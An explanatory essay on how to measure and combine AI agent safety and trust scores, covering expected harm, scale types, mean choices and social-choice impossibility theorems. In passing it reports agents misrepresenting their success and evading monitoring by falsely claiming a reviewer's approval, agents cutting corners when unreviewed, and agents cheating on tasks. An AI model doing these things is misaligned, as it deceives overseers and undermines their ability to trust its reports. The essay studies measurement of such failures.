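Researchers can measure the rates of some failures in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% an agent seriously evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved its work. These rates include only the misconduct that the researchers detected.

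### Weighting failures by severity

The expected harm of relying on an agent for a task is the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its severity, added up over all the kinds:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ.

Probabilities are on an absolute scale, so the scale type of expected harm depends on the scale type of severity. Suppose testers rate severity from 1 to 5. Agent G has a 10% chance of causing a level 2 harm, and agent H has a 4% chance of causing a level 4 harm. The table gives their expected harm under three ways of numbering the levels.

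| Numbers for the five levels | Agent G | Agent H | More harmful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | G |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0.20 | 0.32 | H |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | H |

All three preserve the order of the levels. If only the order has been established, there is no way to tell which agent is expected to do more harm. G is expected to do more harm than H if level 4 is less than 2.5 times as bad as level 2, and less harm if it is more than 2.5 times as bad.

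The last row shows that equal intervals are not enough either, since subtracting 1 from every level leaves the intervals unchanged but still reverses the order. This happens because the formula leaves out harmless runs, which gives them a severity of 0, and subtracting 1 moves the five levels closer to that 0. If we also subtract 1 from the severity of harmless runs, making it −1, and include those runs in the sum, G comes to −0.80 and H to −0.84, so G is again more harmful. An interval scale can therefore rank agents by expected harm if "no harm" is one of its points. To say that one agent's expected harm is twice another's, the scale must have its zero at "no harm", which makes it a ratio scale.

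The order of the harm levels is sometimes enough to rank two agents by expected harm. Suppose agent J has a 2% chance of a harm of level 2 and a 1% chance of a harm of level 4. Its chance of doing harm of level 2 or worse is then 3%, and its chance of doing harm of level 4 is 1%, while agent H's chance of each is 4%. J therefore has the lower expected harm whatever numbers we assign to the levels, as long as the numbers are positive and increase with the level. This comparison can't rank G and H, because G is more likely to do some harm and H is more likely to do serious harm.

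The numbers assigned to severity levels can also determine which failures seem to matter most. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects users' reports of misbehaving agents, and a language model sorts them into categories. The site lists 1,468 incidents as negligible, 1,373 as minor, 618 as significant and 121 as severe. If these levels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the severe incidents account for 7% of the total harm. If the levels count as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the severe incidents account for 61%. A developer who wanted to reduce total harm would have different priorities in the two cases.

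Harms may not even fit a single ranking. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases separately on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on what it did to hide this. An agent that slightly exceeds its task and carefully hides it is hard to rank against one that goes much further without hiding it.

### What existing benchmarks do

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or entirely on sorting tests into two outcomes, such as harmful or harmless, and reporting the share with one of them. Some benchmarks describe this share as the probability of unsafe behaviour. The reviewers object that a probability in safety engineering should account for varying conditions and for failures that depend on each other, whereas the benchmarks typically report a single figure without a margin of error. They recommend calling the figure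 an observed frequency instead.

Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or rules on the use of AI. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the counts as approximate, but coding errors could not explain such a large shortage of well-founded severity scales.

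A good reason for distinguishing the levels doesn't necessarily justify the numbers assigned to them. A medical standard might show that one injury is worse than another without showing that it is twice as bad. The review therefore recommends that designers state whether their levels are equally spaced, grow by multiplication, or include a threshold for catastrophe.

In their own trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues used an established scale with four levels of need, numbered 0 to 3. Experts they consulted weighted the levels 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so level 3 counts ten times as much as level 1. With the original numbers, it would count three times as much. The experts' weights are more informative than the original numbers, but they are still judgements, and another panel might have given different ones.

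The trial also shows that expected harm can reflect how popular an agent is. In conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. Yet Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's total potential harm was about 14 times as great, mainly because they put its platform's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Usage was therefore about 20 times as great, so GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm per conversation was somewhat lower than Claude's. The total is useful to a health authority deciding which company to contact first, but a teenager's parent who wants to know which model can be relied on more needs the figure per conversation.

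### Harm in money, lives and utility

Severity in money has a real zero and an arbitrary unit, such as the dollar or the pound, so it is on a ratio scale. Expected loss is too. Yu and colleagues estimate what a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo might pay each year because users trick the model into copying protected text. They multiply five figures:

- the model's failure rate on such requests in a benchmark, 0.6%;
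- the share of users' requests that are attempts of this kind, about 1%;
- the share of infringements that lead to a legal case, about 0.2%;
- the number of requests a year, about 3.6 million;
- the average damages in a case, about $31,591.

The product is about $13,600 a year, though the researchers claim only that it is around $10,000. If the model failed half as often and nothing else changed, the expected cost would halve, whatever the currency. The estimate is very sensitive to severity. With the researchers' high estimate of damages, $2.9 million, the expected cost would be about $1.25 million.

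The calculation also measures only what the platform pays. About 99.8% of infringements never reach court and so count as harmless, even though they may have harmed the people whose work was copied. A platform could also reduce its expected cost by making infringements harder to discover, without making its agent more trustworthy.

The cost of something that has never happened is harder to estimate. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. This would put those risks on a ratio scale, but the accuracy of the figures would depend on the assumptions behind them.

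Deaths are even simpler to count than money, since there is no unit to choose. But a count of deaths leaves out injuries, leaked records and every other harm. The expected number of deaths is also the same for one certain death as for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths, and people disagree about whether these are equally bad.

Measuring harm in money has a similar problem. Suppose a firm with reserves of $1.5 million can choose between an agent with a 1% chance of losing $1 million and one with a 0.5% chance of losing $2 million. The expected loss is $10,000 in both cases, but only the second agent could bankrupt the firm. For this firm, losing $2 million may be much more than twice as bad as losing $1 million.

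Utility measures how good or bad outcomes are for a particular decision-maker. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive it from choices between gambles. If those choices satisfy certain conditions, including transitivity and completeness, there is a utility function such that the decision-maker always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is an interval scale, because its zero and unit are arbitrary.

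This method can show which of agents G and H is worse for a hospital. Suppose the hospital is indifferent between a certain harm of level 2 and a gamble with a 30% chance of a harm of level 4 and a 70% chance of no harm. Level 4 is then about 3.3 times as bad as level 2 (1/0.3), measured from "no harm". This is more than 2.5, so agent H is worse. If the hospital were instead indifferent when the chance of a level 4 harm was 50%, level 4 would be only twice as bad as level 2, and agent G would be worse.

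With utilities, it is therefore meaningful to say that "relying on H has 1.3 times the expected harm of relying on G", because harm is measured as a loss relative to "no harm". That loss is a difference on an interval scale, and ratios of differences are meaningful. The ratio depends on the hospital's priorities as well as on the agents. However, people's actual choices often violate the conditions, and then no utility function fits them.

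### Is trustworthiness a probability?

Some theorists would equate trustworthiness with the probability of good conduct. The best-known is the sociologist Diego Gambetta. In *Can we trust trust* (1988), he says that when we call someone trustworthy, we mean that they will probably do something that helps us, or at least doesn't harm us, and that this probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. If this is right, trustworthiness has the same scale as probability. Scores of 80 and 40 for agents A and B could then mean that they have an 80% and a 40% chance of behaving well, so A would be twice as likely to do so.

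How high is "high enough" depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent saves a company $10 each time it does a task honestly and costs it $1,000 each time it cheats. The company gains on average only if the agent cheats in less than about 1% of tasks. If the agents behaved as they did in Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra would gain the company an average of $1.92 per task, and Claude Fable 5.2 would cost it $31.41. If cheating cost $100 each time instead, both would be worth using, with average gains of $9.12 and $5.49 per task. The reliance each agent merits therefore changes with the stakes, even when its probability of cheating stays the same.

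Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that the probability is a result of trust rather than the whole of it. In their account, trust consists of beliefs about the other party, such as whether they are competent, willing and persistent. These beliefs lead to a degree of trust and an estimate of risk, and people then decide whether to rely on the other party based on how much risk they accept. Their example is an anxious father whose daughter will be accompanied by a young man from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the young man's character and upbringing rather than the probability of an assault, because he needs reasons to base an estimate on.

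Castelfranchi and Falcone were partly answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to an analysis of commercial risk. They concede that he would be right if trust were merely subjective probability. But they reply that two people with the same estimate of risk may act differently if one doubts a partner's competence and the other doubts the partner's willingness, since these doubts call for different precautions.

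Gambetta has the better case when a company must make a single decision to hand over a task or keep it, and can't adjust anything else. If it knows the probability and severity of every outcome, the reasons for a failure don't change the expected harm. But users can usually change how they use an agent. Suppose two agents each fail on 5% of tasks, one because it misreads long tables and the other because it cuts corners when it expects no review. The company could reduce the first agent's failures by splitting up the tables and the second's by reviewing every task. If it later stopped its reviews, the second agent's failure rate would rise while the first's stayed the same. A buyer who expects reviews to become less frequent therefore has a good reason to choose the first agent, even though both fail equally often today.

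## When is an average of safety scores meaningful?

Most trust scores are averages over tasks, parts of a test or experts. When we compare two agents' averages, the result may depend on the numbers we chose for the scale rather than on the agents. We can check this by applying a permissible transformation to the scores and seeing whether the result stays the same.

### Averaging ratings that only have an order

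*AgentAudit* has four tiers, from worst to best: near-failure, significant deviation, minor deviation and optimal. Suppose agent A is optimal at planning but shows a significant deviation in selecting tools, while agent B shows a minor deviation in both. The table gives their averages under two ways of numbering the tiers.

| Numbers for the four tiers | Agent A | Agent B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
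| 10, 50, 70, 100 | 75 | 70 | A |
| 10, 30, 70, 100 | 65 | 70 | B |

Both numberings put the tiers in the right order. If only their order has been established, neither numbering is more correct, and the claim that A has the higher average is meaningless. *AgentAudit* gives the two modules equal weights (0.10 each), so if A and B scored the same on everything else, A's composite would be one point higher than B's under the first numbering and one point lower under the second.

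The comparison depends on whether the step from minor deviation to optimal is larger than the step from significant deviation to minor deviation. These steps are 30 and 20 points in the first version, and 30 and 40 in the second. Anyone who averages the tiers assumes an answer, perhaps without noticing. In *AgentAudit*, the exact scores that the judge model picks within each tier determine which step is larger.

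Roberts (2009), in *Measurement of Pollution*, gives a similar example with the loudness of machines, rated from 1 (quiet) to 5 (extremely loud). One group of machines has ratings of 5, 3 and 1, and another has 4, 4 and 2. The second group has the higher average (3.33 against 3), but if we renumber the five levels as 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100, the first group has the higher average (65 against 63.33). The second group has the higher median with either numbering. Roberts adds that the objection to averaging doesn't apply if the levels really are equally spaced, because the scale is then not merely ordinal.

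*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) sets out which rules pass the test when all the ratings share one ordinal scale. If a rule must also treat all the ratings alike and never give a lower result when a rating rises, it must pick the rating at a fixed place in the sorted list, such as the lowest, the highest or the middle one. With an even number of ratings, we have to choose one of the two middle ratings, because averaging them would bring back the original problem.

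The most common rating also stays the same under any renumbering, but it can fall when an agent improves. Suppose an agent has three near-failures and four minor deviations, so its most common rating is minor deviation. If two of the minor deviations improve to optimal, its most common rating drops to near-failure.

*AgentAudit*'s composite scores for five models on nine tasks show how much the choice of summary can matter.

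| Model | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 96 | 90 |
| GPT-5 | 80.6 | 95 | 30 |
| Sarvam 105B | 57.6 | 63 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 47 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6 | 21 | 13 |

GPT-5's median score is only one point below Claude Sonnet 5's, even though GPT-5 had a critical failure on two of the nine tasks. A median ignores how bad the worst results are, so it summarizes safety poorly even when it is meaningful. The lowest score has the opposite weakness, because one unlucky run can determine it. Adding tasks can also lower it but never raise it, so it can't fairly compare agents that faced different numbers of tasks.

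The order of the means is fairly secure here, even if we treat the composite scores as only ordinal. To check a pair of models, we sort each model's nine scores from lowest to highest. If one model's score is at least as high at every place in the list, its mean will be at least as high under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. This settles eight of the ten pairs. It doesn't settle Claude Sonnet 5's leads over GPT-5 and Sarvam 105B, because those two models each scored 99 on one task and Claude Sonnet 5's best score was 98. But GPT-5 could overtake Claude Sonnet 5 only if the step from 98 to 99 were more than twice as large as the step from 30 to 94, and such a scale would be hard to defend.

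### What caps and minimum rules need

A rule that takes an agent's lowest score doesn't require equal intervals, but a given score must be equally bad on every component. Suppose one agent scores 40 for security and 50 for planning, and another scores 60 and 45. The second has the higher minimum (45 against 40). If security and planning have separate ordinal scales, we can renumber security alone, turning 40 into 48 and 60 into 70. The first agent now has the higher minimum (48 against 45).

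No other rule can solve this problem. Suppose one agent is better at security and the other at planning. Renumbering the two scales separately can turn their scores into those of any other such pair, so a rule that passes the test must treat all such pairs the same way. It must always favor the agent with better security, always favor the one with better planning, or always call a tie. This result is related to the impossibility theorems about combining rankings.

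*AgentAudit* caps the composite score at 30 if any of three modules scores at or below a threshold, and checking this uses only the order of the scores. If each module had its own threshold, scores wouldn't even need to be comparable across modules, but *AgentAudit* uses the same threshold for all three, so it treats a 29 for execution integrity as seriously as a 29 for security. Yet execution integrity has the lowest weight because the designers regard departures from the expected course of a run as a sign of poor quality rather than outright failure. An agent that works correctly but in a very odd way could therefore get the same capped score as one that attackers can easily control.

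The cap also misses some severe failures, because the security score is itself a weighted sum of six attack scores. An agent could score 0 against jailbreaks, poisoned memories and both kinds of prompt injection, and 100 against the other two kinds of attack. Its security score would be 30, just above the threshold of 29.9. The cap would apply if the security score were the lowest of the six attack scores instead.

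The composite score also depends on whether the cap is applied before or after averaging across runs. Suppose an agent scores 95 on the other nine modules in two runs, but its security score is 20 in one run and 100 in the other. *AgentAudit* caps each run before averaging, so the runs score 30 and 95.4, and the mean is 62.7. If it averaged the module scores first, security would be 60, the cap would not apply and the composite would be 92.2. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, shows that few rules avoid this kind of dependence on order. On a shared interval scale, the minimum, the maximum and the arithmetic mean are the only rules that treat all scores alike, never fall when a score rises and give the same result whether we combine modules or tasks first.

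A tester can treat some components as more important without assuming that the tiers are equally spaced. Marichal describes a weighted minimum, in which a component can have a floor that limits how far it lowers the overall result. Suppose the tester sets the floor for planning at "minor deviation" and gives security no floor. An agent that is optimal at everything except planning, where it nearly fails, gets "minor deviation" overall. If it nearly fails at security instead, it gets "near-failure". Renumbering the tiers in the same order doesn't change either result, because the floors are tiers too. The tiers still have to be comparable across components.

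### Scores in different units

Some safety measures are on ratio scales but have different units. Suppose agent P works for 1 hour between serious errors and handles 10 thousand messages between leaks, while agent Q works for 4 hours and handles 4 thousand messages. Averaging the two numbers for each agent gives 5.5 for P and 4 for Q. If we measure the time in minutes instead, the averages become 35 for P and 122 for Q. The order reverses because each average adds a length of time to a number of messages, so the result depends on the units chosen.

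Dividing every score by the corresponding score of a reference agent removes the units, but the result then depends on the reference.

| Reference | P's scores | P's mean | Q's scores | Q's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 1 and 1 | 1 | 4 and 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Agent Q | 0.25 and 2.5 | 1.375 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

Averaging the ratios of their scores makes Q 2.2 times as good as P, but also makes P 1.375 times as good as Q, because an arithmetic mean overweights large ratios. An agent that is four times as good as the reference on one test and a quarter as good on another averages 2.125, although the two ratios should cancel. A developer who reports a new agent's scores as multiples of the old agent's can therefore make the new agent look better overall when it has only exchanged one strength for another.

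Philip Fleming and John Wallace warned computer scientists about this problem in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986). As Roberts recounts, they used the running times of three computers, R, M and Z, on five test programs. Dividing each running time by R's time on the same program gave averages of 1.00 for R, 1.01 for M and 1.07 for Z, which made R the fastest. Dividing by M's times instead gave averages of 1.32, 1.00 and 1.08, which made M the fastest.

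Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. Relative to P, Q's geometric mean is √(4 × 0.4), or about 1.26. Relative to Q, P's is √(0.25 × 2.5), or about 0.79, which is 1/1.26, so Q is ahead by the same factor whichever agent is the reference. Changing the units from hours to minutes doesn't affect the comparison either, because it multiplies both agents' geometric means by √60 and their ratio stays the same.

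We can show that no other rule does this while also meeting some modest conditions. Let F(x, y) be an agent's average on two tests, where x and y are positive. Changing the units multiplies all the first scores by some number r and all the second scores by some number s. To preserve the ratios between agents, this must multiply every agent's average by the same factor K, so

F(rx, sy) = K(r, s) × F(x, y).

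An average of two equal scores should be that score, so F(1, 1) = 1. Setting x and y to 1 then shows that K(r, s) = F(r, s), and the equation becomes

F(rx, sy) = F(r, s) × F(x, y).

It follows that F(x, y) = F(x, 1) × F(1, y). Each factor turns products into products, so if F is continuous, each factor is a power, and F(x, y) = xᶜyᵈ for some constants c and d. Because F(x, x) = x, the constants add up to 1. If the two tests count equally, each constant is ½, and F(x, y) is √(xy), the geometric mean.

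Roberts credits Luce with proving in 1964 that the rule must be a product of powers. In *On the possible merging functions*, Aczél and Roberts (1989) added the conditions that single out the geometric mean. Across many combinations of scale types and conditions, they found that the arithmetic mean is often the only rule allowed, and the geometric mean even more often. For example, only the arithmetic mean is allowed when the components are on interval scales with a shared unit but separate zeros. Moving one component's zero then shifts every agent's average by the same amount, so the gaps between agents don't change.

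*Determining merged relative scores* shows that even if we only want to rank agents, a continuous rule whose ranking doesn't depend on the reference must order them by a product of powers of their scores.

### Where the geometric mean goes wrong

The computer scientist James Smith objected to Fleming and Wallace's advice in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988). He argued that users care about the total time a computer takes to do their work, and that the geometric mean isn't proportional to that time. The geometric mean gives consistent rankings whichever computer is the reference, but Smith called it "consistently wrong". In one example, a processor was the slowest of three by arithmetic mean and the fastest by geometric mean, based on the same running times.

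The objection carries over to failures. The table gives the failure rates of two invented agents on two kinds of task.

| | Agent S | Agent T |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.1% | 1% |
| Payments | 10% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 1% | 1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.05% | 1% |

The geometric means are equal, but over 1,000 emails and 1,000 payments, S would fail 101 times on average and T 20. The arithmetic mean reflects this difference because each rate is failures divided by tasks, and there are as many emails as payments. If 90% of the tasks were emails, the email rate should have a weight of 0.9 and the payment rate 0.1.

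Even the arithmetic mean misleads if we invert the same rates to get tasks per failure. S completes an average of 1,000 emails or 10 payments per failure, and T completes 100 of either. The arithmetic means are 505 and 100, which makes S look five times as good. For figures like these, Smith recommends the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It gives 19.8 for S and 100 for T, consistent with the total failures. For comparisons with a reference, he advises combining the scores before dividing by the reference's total.

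Counting successes instead of failures can also reverse how two agents rank by geometric mean. Suppose one agent passes 99% of one test and 60% of another, while a second agent passes 90% and 80%. The second has the higher geometric mean of pass rates (84.9% against 77.1%), but the first has the lower geometric mean of failure rates (6.3% against 14.1%). The second agent has the better arithmetic mean either way.

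A single zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero. An agent that never fails on email tasks in testing but fails on 60% of payments has a geometric mean failure rate of 0%, the same as an agent that never fails at all. The geometric mean is best reserved for positive scores whose units have no agreed conversion. Failure rates on similar tasks don't need it, because they already share a unit.

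### Weights are rates of exchange

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how many points on one component make up for a point on another, and this depends on the size of the points. We therefore can't judge how important security is from its weight of 0.08 alone. If *AgentAudit* reported security from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, it would have to raise the weight from 0.08 to 0.8 to keep the same ranking. If it kept the weight at 0.08, even a complete failure of security would lower an agent's score by at most 0.8 points.

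The same thing happens when testers stretch a scale. Suppose every agent scores between 90 and 95 for security, and the testers convert these scores so that 90 becomes 0 and 95 becomes 100. A difference of one point becomes a difference of 20, so if the weights stay the same, security counts for 20 times as much as before, although nobody has decided that it is more important. To set the weight, an expert needs to know what a given change in each score means for an agent's behaviour. The expert can then say how large a loss in planning they would accept for a given gain in security, which can't be worked out from a rating of security's importance on a scale from 1 to 10.

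Roberts gives an example from air pollution. In the early 1970s, analysts added up the masses of all the pollutants and concluded that carbon monoxide accounted for more than half of the total. But carbon monoxide is far less harmful than the same mass of nitrogen oxides. US health standards allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide over 24 hours and only 330 of nitrogen oxides. When analysts divided each pollutant's mass by its limit, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2%. Both calculations are meaningful as long as all the masses are in the same unit, but they weight the pollutants differently. The first counts equal masses equally, while the second counts about 24 units of carbon monoxide as one unit of nitrogen oxides.

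Roberts also questions the second calculation, because it treats five pollutants at 20% of their limits the same as one pollutant at its limit, even if the low levels do no damage. Averaging with fixed weights has the same effect on trust scores. Without its cap, *AgentAudit* would give 92 both to an agent that scores 92 on everything and to one that scores 100 on nine modules and 0 on security.

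Equal weights also set rates of exchange between scores, and those rates depend on how someone has divided up the tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in the statistical model behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. The model uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar ones in effect doubles its weight, even though the answers are the same. They suggest fitting the model to the results on individual questions instead.

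Splitting one test into two can reverse a ranking based on a simple average. Suppose one agent scores 90 for resisting jailbreaks and 60 for privacy, while another scores 60 and 85. The first agent leads by 75 to 72.5. If the testers split the privacy test into medical and financial privacy, and each agent gets its old privacy score on both, the second agent leads by 76.7 to 70. Ranking agents by their lowest score would avoid this problem, because repeating a score doesn't change which is lowest.

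Five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied test refusal of harmful requests, so a plain average gives refusal five-eighths of the weight. Testers can avoid this imbalance by giving each kind of behaviour a weight before they choose the tests, then dividing that weight among the tests of that behaviour.

### What each kind of average requires

The table assumes that the weights stay fixed. The geometric mean requires the least comparability between components but the most information about each one.

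| Rule | Scale each component needs | What must be comparable across components | What we can compare between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum or median | Ordinal | Levels | Order |
| Threshold that triggers a cap | Ordinal | Levels, if one threshold serves several components | Which agents fall below it |
| Arithmetic mean | Interval | Units | Order and ratios of differences |
| Arithmetic mean, for claims such as "twice as high" | Ratio | Units | Ratios |
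| Harmonic mean | Ratio, with positive scores | Units | Ratios |
| Geometric mean | Ratio, with positive scores | Nothing | Ratios |

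## Can unlike dimensions be combined into one ranking?

A buyer might know each agent's failure rate on routine tasks, its position on a latent-trait scale of resistance to manipulation, and an expert's rating of its honesty as poor, fair, good or excellent. No ordinary average suits all three, because an arithmetic mean requires a shared unit and a geometric mean requires ratio scales. Economists have long studied how to combine many people's preferences into one social ranking. Their theorems also apply to agents if we treat each dimension of trustworthiness as a voter and each agent as a candidate.

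### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known of these theorems around 1950. D’Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, restate it for words such as "healthy" and "athletic", which also depend on several dimensions. For agents, the conditions are:

- **Ordering.** The rule ranks every pair of agents, and its rankings are transitive.
- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works whatever scores the agents have.
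- **Weak Pareto.** An agent that is better than another on every dimension ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The ranking of two agents depends only on their own scores, not on those of any third agent.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no dimension on which being better always guarantees a higher overall rank.
- **Ordinal scales without comparability.** Renumbering each dimension separately, in any way that preserves its order, doesn't change the overall ranking.

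With two or more dimensions and at least three agents, no rule meets all six conditions.

The case of two dimensions, such as security and planning, shows why. When each of two agents is better on one dimension, separate renumbering forces a rule to always favor security, always favor planning or always call a tie. Always favoring one dimension makes that dimension a dictator, and always calling a tie breaks transitivity. For example, suppose three agents have security and planning scores of (3, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 1). The second agent ties with each of the others, so transitivity requires the first and third to tie, but the first is better than the third on both dimensions.

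A majority vote becomes possible with three dimensions, but it can produce a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* gives an example from the formal logic questions in HELM, a public collection of test results. The table ranks three older models by accuracy, running time in seconds and answer length in bytes, with shorter times and answers ranked higher.

| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
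| Second | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| Third | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two.

### How often do real rankings conflict?

Arrow's theorem shows only that some combinations of scores cause trouble for any rule. *Beyond Arrow* examines how common such combinations are in HELM's results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. In 51 of the subjects, at least one choice of models and metrics produced a majority cycle.

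Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but violates independence. On high-school world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

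These counts overstate how often conflicts occur, because a subject is counted even if only one combination produces a conflict. Across all combinations of models, metrics and subjects in the main experiment, majority voting gave a transitive ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

One reason is that the rankings are often single-peaked. This means we can arrange the models along a line so that each metric has one best point, and models rank lower on that metric the further they are from that point in either direction. If the number of metrics is also odd, a theorem by Duncan Black guarantees that majority voting is transitive. Rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics (41%). The figure was 99% when all the metrics measured accuracy, but 33% when at least one measured efficiency.

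None of these metrics concerns safety, so the percentages don't apply to trust scores, though the contrast between like and unlike metrics probably does. Tests that reward refusal rank models similarly, so voting among them should rarely produce cycles. Tests of refusal, truthfulness and context-dependent harm are more likely to conflict, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that these are three separate factors. Rankings could also be single-peaked if agents differed mainly in strictness and each test had its own ideal level.

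Other studies have found similar conflicts between rankings. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compared models two at a time and found many groups of models connected by cycles, so there may be no single best order. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied several voting rules to GLUE, an older set of language tests. The human baseline ranked up to 13 places higher under these rules than it did by average score. The researchers also picked two systems at random and added others one at a time. The order of the first two changed about eight times per trial on average under the Borda rule, which awards points for each place, but never changed when systems were ranked by average score.

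However, a ranking rule that violates independence can be harder to rig. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks when models were ranked by average win rate, 13 when ranked by average score and 12 under majority voting. Ranking by win rate is equivalent to the Borda rule when there are no ties, so a third model can easily change how it orders two others. A buyer who suspects developers of training for the test might still reasonably give up independence.

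### Dimensions on different types of scale

Arrow's theorem assumes that every dimension is merely ordinal. D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider this assumption one of the best to reject. Without it, weighted sums meet the theorem's other conditions if the dimensions are on interval scales with comparable units, and weighted products meet them if the dimensions are on ratio scales with no negative values. Both methods require all the dimensions to be on the same type of scale.

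A theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya covers dimensions on different types of scale. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) derives the version given here from Khmelnitskaya's results. In this version, the dimensions fall into two or more groups, each with one of seven types of scale, and dimensions in different groups aren't comparable.

| Scale in the group | Comparable within the group | Permissible changes |
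|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Nothing | A separate increasing function for each dimension |
| Ordinal | Levels | One increasing function for all |
| Interval | Nothing | ax + b, with separate a and b |
| Interval | Units | ax + b, with the same a but separate b |
| Interval | Levels and units | ax + b, with the same a and b |
| Ratio | No shared unit | ax, with separate a |
| Ratio | Levels and units | ax, with the same a |

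In every case, a is positive. The theorem keeps four of Arrow's conditions: ordering, unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto. It adds four others:

- **Pareto indifference.** Two agents with the same score on every dimension rank equally.
- **Continuity.** If one agent ranks above another, it still does after any sufficiently small change in their scores.
- **Informational invariance across subgroups.** Applying permissible changes to each group separately doesn't alter the ranking.
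- **Weak subgroup non-dictatorship.** The overall ranking doesn't depend on one group alone.

With at least three agents, no rule meets all eight conditions. Any rule that meets the other seven makes one group of dimensions a complete dictator, so the remaining dimensions don't even break ties. If the dimensions within that group aren't comparable, a single dimension determines the whole ranking.

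Two dimensions in separate groups are enough to show how this happens. Multiplying each dimension by its own positive number is permissible for all seven types of scale. If one agent is at (1, −1) and another is at (0, 0), multiplying the first dimension by r and the second by s moves the first agent to (r, −s) and leaves the other at (0, 0). Since r and s can be any positive numbers, every agent with a positive first score and a negative second score must compare with (0, 0) in the same way.

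These agents can't all tie with (0, 0), because (2, −1) is better than (1, −2) on both dimensions. Suppose they all rank above (0, 0). Then an agent at (0.001, −1,000) does too, so a tiny gain on the first dimension outweighs a huge loss on the second. By continuity, an agent at (0, −1,000) must be at least as good as one at (0, 0), so the loss doesn't count at all. If the agents all rank below (0, 0), the second dimension determines the ranking by the same reasoning. The full proof extends this result to all pairs of agents.

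### Which condition should go?

Hedden and Nebel think something must be wrong with the theorem's conditions, because a dimension that never affects a ranking is hardly a dimension of the concept. They consider several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

If we gave up transitivity or completeness, we could use majority voting or dominance, but Hedden and Nebel are inclined to think that comparisons such as "more democratic than" have both properties. We could also use a rule that only picks a winner, which is often all a buyer needs. But this doesn't explain what "more trustworthy than" means for the other agents, and Hedden and Nebel suspect that a similar impossibility theorem holds for such rules.

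Hedden and Nebel would keep weak Pareto even for dimensions such as caution, where an agent can have too much, by redefining the dimension as closeness to the ideal amount. They also doubt that we can compare levels across unlike dimensions, since it seems senseless to ask whether someone is more courageous than they are honest.

Dropping continuity allows a strict order of priority. For example, a buyer could rank agents by failure rate and use the other dimensions only to break ties. An agent that fails on 1.00% of tasks would then rank above one that fails on 1.01%, however much better the second was on the other dimensions. Some rules without continuity avoid giving one dimension absolute priority, but they have similar jumps. Without continuity, the other conditions also rule out treating any two groups symmetrically if an agent must rank higher whenever it is better on one dimension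 and no worse on the rest.

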